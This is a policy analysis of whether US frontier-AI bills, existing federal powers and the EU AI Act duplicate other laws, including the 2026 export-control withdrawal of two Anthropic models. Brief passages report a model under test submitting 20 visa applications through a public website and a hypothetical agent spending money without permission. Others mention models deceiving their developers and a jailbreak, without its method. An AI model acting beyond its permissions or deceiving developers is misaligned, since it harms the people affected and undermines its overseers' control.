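Some people used the duplication claim against the draft itself, saying it would add little because three states already had similar requirements. Parts of the text supported this argument. Bullock notes that some of its transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's SB 53.

But statutes with nearly the same wording can work very differently. SB 53 lets a developer comply while saying very little. Bullock cites xAI, whose framework gives only a cursory description of its safety practices. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents.

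The difference is larger for audits. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow accepted standards, but it gives no agency explicit power to define these requirements. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who asks few questions may win more business. The draft would have had a federal agency license auditors, write rules on their conflicts of interest and withdraw licences from bad auditors. Federal audits would therefore have overlapped with Illinois audits without duplicating them.

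This advantage depends on officials using their powers. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would have made the work a priority. The draft also did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate.

Bullock makes a good duplication claim of his own about whistleblowers, because he identifies the existing protection, the people it covers and what it leaves out. The draft protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law. State laws already protect people who do that, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live, so the federal section would have added little for most of them. Bullock would instead protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

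### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier sections as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill's national standard would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk.

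The override now covered only those three subjects, which brought the bill much closer to one-to-one preemption. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate companies that deploy AI. The sponsors also closed most of the gaps in the June draft. Any developer that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report incidents, whatever its revenue. The normal deadline for reporting fell to 72 hours, and the list of incidents now included models that deceive their developers. The bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, a new power with no counterpart in the three state laws.

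*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that, under the bill, state attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports. A state that lost its own reporting law could then still learn about an incident without requiring the developer to write a second report.

The remaining problem was a possible gap between state and federal requirements. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. But it asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Officials would need time to write rules and license auditors, and if Illinois's audit requirement ended on the day the bill became law, developers might face no audit requirement in the meantime. The bill also appears to have no clause to revive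 the state duties if a court struck down the federal ones.

Drafters can easily fix both defects. A sponsor who believes that the federal duties replace the state ones should not object to making the override depend on the federal duties.

The bill moved slowly after that. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models. In early September, LegiScan's public tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

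### A Senate duty of care and a federal floor

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would do more. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

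A federal duty of care would overlap with negligence law, but the power to block a release would not. The senators had published no text when Stan wrote in September, so nobody could tell whether the override would match the new duties or affect ordinary negligence claims. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published a separate outline of six principles. It covers catastrophic risks and other harms from AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

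On 19 November, after the midterm elections, House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

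| Proposal | What it would override | Federal duty in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most AI-specific state laws, for ten years | None for AI developers |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | State laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, with gaps |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | State rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus an emergency power |
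| Senate draft (reported September 2026) | State AI laws; extent unpublished | Duty of care; power to block releases |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Would let states adopt stronger protections | Frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power |

A federal floor avoids the gaps that would open if a federal law overrode state laws without covering the same ground, but it can leave duplication. A developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government, California, New York and Illinois. If the three states accepted compliance with the federal rules under their equivalence clauses, much of this duplication would disappear without preemption.

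Companies would still have to follow any stronger state rules. They may reasonably prefer one national standard, and CSIS suggests that the modest state laws already enacted could serve as a model for it. But a stronger state rule imposes a duty that federal law does not, so a company that objects to the rule is objecting to that extra duty.

None of these proposals has become law. Beyer said in November that the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking comments on it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

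## What powers did US agencies already have over frontier AI developers?

Because Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law, federal agencies have had to use older statutes. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, proposed a way for agencies to test new models that it said would require "no new legislation and no novel legal authority". Developers would agree to share models with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a few weeks before release if the models had materially new capabilities. Officials would use those weeks to identify threats and respond.

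Agencies could already test a model if its developer agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models available for such testing since 2024, though no statute required it. But any developer could refuse, so the claim that agencies already have the tools depends on what they can do without a company's consent.

### The 2024 survey

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, examined whether eleven groups of federal powers could add up to a full oversight regime, in which the government would track and license AI chips and the creation of frontier models, and license the models' release. Its short answer was "no", even though it included powers that officials were unlikely to use and that courts might not let them use.

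Supporting a licensing regime was a demanding standard for an existing power to meet. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require licenses, so a power too weak to support licensing might still duplicate a duty to file a report.

### Information under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president steer private industry for national defence, a term Congress has since widened repeatedly. Section 705 lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as long as the president considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the act.

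President Biden's executive order on AI, which OpenAI had cited against SB 1047, relied on the act. The order required developers to report safety-test results, how they trained and secured a model, and who held its *weights*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

This is good evidence for the claim that agencies need no new statute, because the demand reached the right companies and applied before any harm occurred. But the LawAI memorandum described the demand as unusual. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Requiring reports on an "ongoing basis" was new. Critics argued that the act covered production and could not support restrictions. The memorandum found their arguments weak, but nobody had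 yet brought a case to test them. The department had also not published detailed rules on what companies had to report.

The demand ended when President Trump revoked the order, although Congress had not changed the statute. The act is also temporary. Its 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so whether it still counts as existing law depends on what Congress has done since.

Other parts of the act are more powerful in theory. The president could direct scarce chips to developers that meet safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. When the memorandum appeared, no president had used the power to allocate materials since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used a related power to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to hold back a product. The act can also protect companies from antitrust suits if they make a safety agreement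 that the president approves, but it cannot require them to join one.

### Export licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, either to any country or to certain ones. The list can include software and data. Under the *deemed export* rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country.

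BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without proposing a rule and inviting comments. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The LawAI memorandum predicted that the government would soon use export controls in new ways to oversee AI.

Export control regulations generally stop applying to a model's weights once the developer posts them for anyone to download, because the regulations exempt published software. Export controls therefore work best on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then help only at certain chokepoints.

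Removing the exception might violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. Weights may deserve less protection than ordinary code because no human can read them. In October 2026 it was still unclear whether they are speech at all, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026). *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

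Export law also covers only exports, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have very little to license if a company trained a dangerous model with American staff and sold access only to Americans.

### Emergency powers and weapons laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. Presidents do this often. The LawAI memorandum reports that the act was the only or main statute behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976.

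The government could use this power to make a foreign developer meet security conditions before selling a model in the United States, or to make an American developer evaluate a model before selling access abroad. Biden's order relied on it for a proposed rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models. But the act exempts personal communications and "informational materials", which may include model weights. The act is also a poor fit for dangers that arise entirely within the United States.

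Other federal statutes forbid people to develop biological or chemical weapons or knowingly help others do so, and let the government sue to stop them. A prosecutor might argue that a company knowingly helps when it releases a model it knows would be useful to a weapon-maker. The memorandum expressed doubt that judges would accept that the company acted "knowingly". When it was published, no court had heard such a case against the maker of a general-purpose technology. These laws also do not require developers to test their models for this danger.

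### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it includes a claim or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead reasonable ones. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

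The FTC can act against practices "likely to cause" injury, so it need not wait for an injury as a plaintiff in a negligence case must. It can also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive people. In its data security cases, the FTC argued that failing to take reasonable precautions was itself unfair. Most of those companies settled and agreed to adopt security practices and submit to outside audits. Some settlements in related cases required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. The FTC can also study an industry and demand confidential information from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

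The LawAI memorandum suggested that the FTC could use such settlements to create something like a licensing regime, though only one company at a time and only as a stopgap. It also reported the view that consumer protection would be an "awkward tool" against weapons development.

If a developer advertised that its software agent never spends money without permission, but its own tests showed that the agent sometimes does, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. The developer could avoid most of this trouble by promising less. If another developer advertised nothing about safety and discovered that its unreleased model could disable power stations, it would have misled no customer, and the people at risk would not be its customers. The FTC might still call the company's conduct unfair, but it would have to persuade a court to extend consumer law a long way.

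### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It criticised "overly burdensome regulation", called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because it invoked no statute that would support one.

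On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

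The order did not violate the literal wording of the president's disclaimer, which covered only what his own order authorised. The closing provisions of the president's order also preserved any authority that a department already had by law.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a *jailbreak* (a way around Fable's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and other companies' public models could also find them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold. Without either, outsiders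 could not judge whether the model had been too dangerous.

The power was also poorly suited to the danger, because the order distinguished between users only by nationality, and an American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American criminals would have kept access while Anthropic's foreign security researchers lost theirs. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, the withdrawal also hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

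The government lifted the ban as suddenly as it had imposed it, and the models returned on 1 July.

### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis was weaker than its effect suggests. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the Commerce Department's letter, which *Bloomberg* had published. The department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nationals of every country. It did not explain what military-intelligence use it feared. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

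It is harder to say whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by *distillation*, asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. The rules do not treat sharing the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

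Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which some of the model's individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build something like a hacking tool. This might justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. He therefore finds the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

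In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered remote use. Such a bill would have seemed to duplicate existing law to anyone judging by the events of June, but most export lawyers would not have seen it that way.

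One affected business sued on 23 June. The government lifted the ban eight days later, so the court had little time to settle the question.

### When voluntary testing stops being voluntary

The June order seems to have changed how other developers treated government requests. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. On 8 July *Axios* reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

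*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to an unofficial licensing regime. The Center is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology group on the right, reached the same conclusion in June. Neither paper can prove that OpenAI would have released the model on schedule if Commerce had not acted against Anthropic. Still, OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products, so it had good reason to agree to a delay.

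The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The process for testing models' cyber abilities is classified (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

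Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models they test, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

### Subpoenas and a duty to report

The FTC moved more slowly and had a stronger legal basis for acting. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency began its investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the investigation to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

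*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency was considering whether the companies had misled customers. It planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

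The subpoenas show that at least one federal agency can force a frontier developer to hand over safety records. But officials issued them after the incidents, when they already had reason to ask. If an agency must know about a problem before it can request the documents, it cannot rely on subpoenas to discover problems.

The White House tried to fill this gap in October. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded by requiring all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported this. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026),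 the officials called reporting a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

A week later the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build the system for receiving the reports. He would not have needed to build one if a federal agency had already been receiving such reports. The Defense Production Act might have provided a legal basis for the mandate, if its information powers were still in force.

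FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force, which makes the two efforts easier to coordinate but makes each a poor backup for the other. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws over the safety of its chatbot.

### How well the older powers worked

| Power | Forecast by LawAI in 2024 | By October 2026 |
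|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reasonably likely to serve AI oversight again | Trump had revoked the order behind the reporting demand |
| Export controls | New uses likely in the near future | Commerce had blocked foreign access to two models for 19 days |
| Emergency economic powers | Already behind a proposed rule on cloud companies | Trump had revoked the order behind that rule |
| FTC authority | Somewhat likely to help track AI development; unlikely to license it | The FTC had demanded records from two developers |

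The memorandum was right about export controls, which gave Washington power to act without a new statute. One letter took two leading models off the market within hours, faster than most regulators could act under a law written for the purpose. Even the Center for American Progress, a severe critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

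But officials decided when to use these powers and against whom. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A published standard would have made it easier to check whether safety was the reason. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch models off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

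The older powers also did not impose most of the requirements in the frontier bills. A developer that obtained every export licence it needed, made no false claims and answered every subpoena still had no federal duty to write a safety framework, hire an auditor or test a model before release. On the six-question test, the federal powers covered the right companies and some of the right harms, but no company had to produce the information until an official asked for it.

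The duplication claim is stronger against the part of the FRONTIER Act that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. In June, Commerce achieved nearly the same result using its existing export control powers. But those powers depend on a disputed definition of an export and do little about models sold only to Americans. An opponent could fairly ask the sponsors how the new power would work alongside export controls, and whether the Secretary could use those controls to avoid any limits that Congress placed on the new power.

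## Did the EU AI Act duplicate product safety law?

Makers of machines and medical devices complained that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would make them do the same work twice. They had a better case than most critics of American AI bills, who often struggled to name an older law that made anyone test an AI system before its release. European manufacturers could name several, because long before the Act, a company could not sell a lift or a pacemaker in the EU without first showing that it was safe.

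The claim of duplication was partly right. The Act overlapped heavily with product safety law, and a few duties were nearly identical. But it also added requirements that product safety law lacked, especially on training data, and it already let manufacturers combine much of the work of complying with both.

### How the Act reaches products

A manufacturer must put most regulated products through a *conformity assessment* before selling them in the EU. The manufacturer identifies the safety requirements that apply, tests the product against them, writes a technical file and signs a declaration that the product complies. It can do all of this itself for many products, but for riskier ones it must hire a *notified body*, a testing organisation that a national government has approved, to examine the design or the company's quality controls. The work is easier if the manufacturer follows a *harmonised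 standard*, because authorities then presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The AI Act builds on EU product safety law. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections.

Section A lists laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product rules, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) explain. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. A high-risk AI system in one of these products must meet both the AI Act's requirements and the product law's. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and other products with separate approval systems. For these, the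 sector's own law mostly applies instead of the Act's requirements, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

Machinery was in Section A when the Act passed, so a manufacturer with an AI safety component faced two laws at once.

### One assessment for two laws

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the 2026 changes to the Act, saying manufacturers would no longer face "double conformity assessment". That was a misleading description of the 2024 Act, because Article 43 required manufacturers of Section A products to follow the product law's assessment procedure and check the AI requirements as part of it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes the separate internal and third-party procedures that the Act created for other high-risk systems.

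Other articles deal with paperwork. *Article 8*, as published by the European Commission, lets companies integrate AI tests and documents into the procedures that product law already requires, to "avoid duplication". Article 11 requires a single technical file covering both laws. Companies can also add the Act's risk management and quality management duties to systems they already run. Together these articles act as an equivalence clause for procedures, because they let companies use one file for both laws while still requiring all the same content.

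The manufacturers still had practical complaints. Some feared that too few notified bodies would have the separate designation they needed to assess AI for the long term. The technical standards for the AI Act were also late, so although a company could put everything in one file, it had no agreed standard for satisfying both laws with the same test. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief on the Act, lists redundant documentation and the limited capacity of notified bodies among companies' concerns.

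Whether the Act repeated product law's substance is a separate question, and it requires going through the duties one at a time.

### A driverless forklift

Suppose a company builds a driverless forklift for warehouses. Its software has learned from thousands of images to recognise people, and stops the forklift when someone is in the way. If the software fails, the forklift can crush a worker.

The existing law in this case is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission proposed it on the same day in April 2021 as the AI Act, so its drafters already had machine learning in mind. The AI Act text used for comparison is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy.

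| Subject | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Result for the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Find and reduce hazards, including foreseeable ones from behaviour that evolves after sale | Nearly the same for injuries; new for fundamental rights |
| Data | Training and test data must meet quality criteria, with checks for bias | Describe the data and testing, where appropriate | Mostly new |
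| Human oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | The machine must communicate its planned actions, obey a stop command and remain correctable | Similar |
| Logging | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Keep data on safety decisions for one year and a log of safety software versions for five | Similar, with longer periods in machinery law |
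| Documents | Technical file on the AI system | Technical file on the machine, including safety software code if an authority needs it | Similar; one file can serve both |
| Security | Resist attacks on the data, the model and the system | Protect safety software from corruption and withstand foreseeable attacks | Similar |

The table provides considerable support for the manufacturers' position. Anyone who had carefully assessed the forklift's hazards under machinery law would have done much of the risk management the AI Act requires. In some rows, the Machinery Regulation is more specific than the AI Act. It requires the forklift, where relevant, to communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, and it prohibits the forklift from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space".

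The data row is different because the AI Act requires the manufacturer to check whether its training images represent the people who will be in the warehouse, and machinery law does not. Suppose that almost all the images show people standing up, and the software often misses a worker who is kneeling to pick up a box. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to deal with foreseeable hazards, and a good test would probably reveal this one. But checking the images may reveal the problem before anyone thinks of testing for a kneeling worker.

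Even the logging rules differ in purpose. Under machinery law, the company keeps records only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. The AI Act's logs are also meant to help the company and its customers notice problems while the system is in use. A company could presumably design one recording system to satisfy both laws.

On the six-question test, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation covered the same manufacturer, applied before sale and dealt mainly with the same harm. But a company that fully complied with the Machinery Regulation would still have had to do data checks, and possibly more work on human oversight. The AI Act therefore overlapped with machinery law, and several of its duties nearly duplicated it.

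It was also unclear how far machinery law reached. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that always need an outside assessment. Two involve safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that software trained before sale counts as self-evolving even if it never changes afterwards, because training makes it complex and hard to predict.

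Intertek sells testing, so it would gain from the broader reading, though its safety argument is reasonable. On a narrower reading, only software that keeps learning would qualify. The forklift might then not be required to have an outside assessment under machinery law, and so might also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which depends on such an assessment. The case for relying on machinery law to replace the AI Act therefore depends on which reading is correct.

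### Software that reads chest scans

Suppose another company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to examine. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 treats the software as a device. According to GMP Publishing's *EU* summary, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national officials, classes such software as high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Most diagnostic software of this kind needs that assessment.

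| Subject | AI Act | Medical Device Regulation | Result for the scan reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process throughout the system's life | A continuous process throughout the device's life | Nearly the same; the AI Act adds fundamental rights |
| Data | Quality criteria for training and test data, with checks for bias | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as intended | New duty, with some shared evidence |
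| Human oversight | Users must be able to interpret and override the output | Reduce errors in use and supply clear instructions | Partly new |
| Logging | Record events automatically | No general equivalent | New |
| Documents | One technical file covering both laws | Technical file | Same file with more content |
| Serious incidents | Report breaches of fundamental rights law | Report incidents that harm or could harm patients | Already divided between the two laws |

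The risk management rules are the closest match in either comparison. Both laws describe a "continuous iterative process" that a company must keep updating, and the AI Act seems to have borrowed the wording. A device maker with a good risk management system would need to add AI-specific risks to it, but would have no reason to build a second one.

The AI Act also avoids duplicate incident reporting for medical devices. Device companies must already report serious incidents to medical authorities, so the Act only requires them to report incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights. If the software misses a tumour and a patient dies, the company reports under device law alone.

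The main addition was again the requirements on data. If most of the training scans came from men, the software might miss more tumours in women. Device law would require the company to have clinical evidence, but good average results could hide the difference unless someone compared the two groups. The AI Act requires the company to check the data for biases likely to affect people's health. This also helps a notified body, which can ask to see what the company found.

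The coordination group and the EU's AI Board published joint answers about the two laws in June 2025. The answers cover risk, conformity assessment and changes that a manufacturer plans in advance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*). But they are not legally binding (MDCG, 2025), so a company that follows them could still find that a court interprets the law differently. This uncertainty is a drawback of having two laws, even where their requirements are the same.

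The AI Act therefore overlapped with both machinery law and medical device law. Machinery law dealt more explicitly with machine learning, while medical device law had a more developed system for clinical evidence, quality management and incident reports.

### Where the €600,000 came from

DIGITALEUROPE's statement on the 2026 changes, *AI omnibus* (2026), said that moving machinery out of Section A would save a typical small or medium-sized firm "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs". This is the most precise cost claim in the European debate, but its basis is weak.

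DIGITALEUROPE says in a footnote that the figure is "based on" a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, but it did not show its calculation. The study examined technical standards under the AI Act, and its summary lists "double regulation" and the annual cost of complying with standards as separate problems. The cost of meeting the AI Act's standards is a duplicate cost only if the company has already paid for the same work under another law.

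Other accounts of the same study give smaller individual figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the study for an annual operating cost of €300,000, and also lists more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The article does not say whether the €300,000 already includes certification and staff. Adding all three gives roughly €600,000, which may be how DIGITALEUROPE reached its total. The European AI Forum (EAIF) reported in *EAIF newsletter* that even smaller companies expected to pay up to €200,000 a year for the AI Act alone. EAIF represents AI businesses and had no obvious reason to understate the cost.

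The study's evidence came from interviews with 23 AI providers. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article about the study published on the OECD's AI website, these included Mistral, which builds general-purpose models, and the defence company Helsing. Their staff are informed about AI standards, but neither company is a typical small machine builder. The providers interviewed were also making predictions, because the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect.

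Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. These roles give him opposing interests, since a testing company may profit from strict rules while the association's members pay to comply with them. The study discloses both roles, and they don't discredit it.

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that cost about €170,000 to supply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The maximum total, €14,500, is about one fortieth of DIGITALEUROPE's figure.

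The Commission's estimate was probably too optimistic for small firms. The study behind it separately put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that has none. A machine builder without such a system could face that bill in its first year, while a medical device company, which must already have one, would be allowed to extend it. The largest expense therefore falls on companies for which the requirement duplicates existing law the least.

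Suppose, using invented figures, that risk assessment and documentation for the forklift cost €120,000 under machinery law, and the AI Act's extra data checks cost €80,000. A company that repeats the risk assessment and documentation for the AI Act spends €320,000. If it uses one file for both laws, as the 2024 Act allowed, it spends €200,000. Only the €120,000 saved is duplicate cost. Dropping the data checks would save another €80,000, but then nobody would have to examine the data.

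Two other figures in the debate don't measure duplication either. The German AI Association (2026) cited the Commission's forecast that its changes would save up to €5 billion by 2029, but that forecast covered a wider digital package, which also changed rules on data and cybersecurity. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 628 German AI startups and found a much larger share of high-risk companies than the Commission had assumed. If that finding is right, the Act's total cost to the economy will be higher, but it doesn't show how much of the compliance work other laws already required.

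I found no independent estimate of how much duplication costs a product manufacturer. Someone could produce one by following a few companies through both assessments and recording which tests they repeated.

### Germany's push and the May deal

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act in a bill known as the AI omnibus. The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules, partly because standards were late, and to simplify several procedures. The original proposal would have tied the start of those rules to a later Commission decision that standards and other support were ready. The German AI Association, which broadly welcomed the omnibus, objected that companies could not plan around an uncertain date.

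The proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which contains the amendments the European Parliament adopted on 26 March, still lists only the AI Act and an aviation law in its title. Meanwhile, DIGITALEUROPE led a joint letter from over 50 associations pressing for further changes, and moving machinery to Section B was among industry's main requests.

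Germany, which has a large machine-building industry, took up the cause. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives in April that he would try "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket". His promise went well beyond the duplication claim, because an exemption for industrial AI could remove duties that appear in no other law as well as repeated ones.

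Negotiators from Parliament and the member states failed to reach an agreement in late April but reached one early on 7 May. The Act's overlap with industrial product laws was a main subject of the final night of talks. The agreement moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices and most other products in Section A, with a promise that the Commission would deal with their overlaps later.

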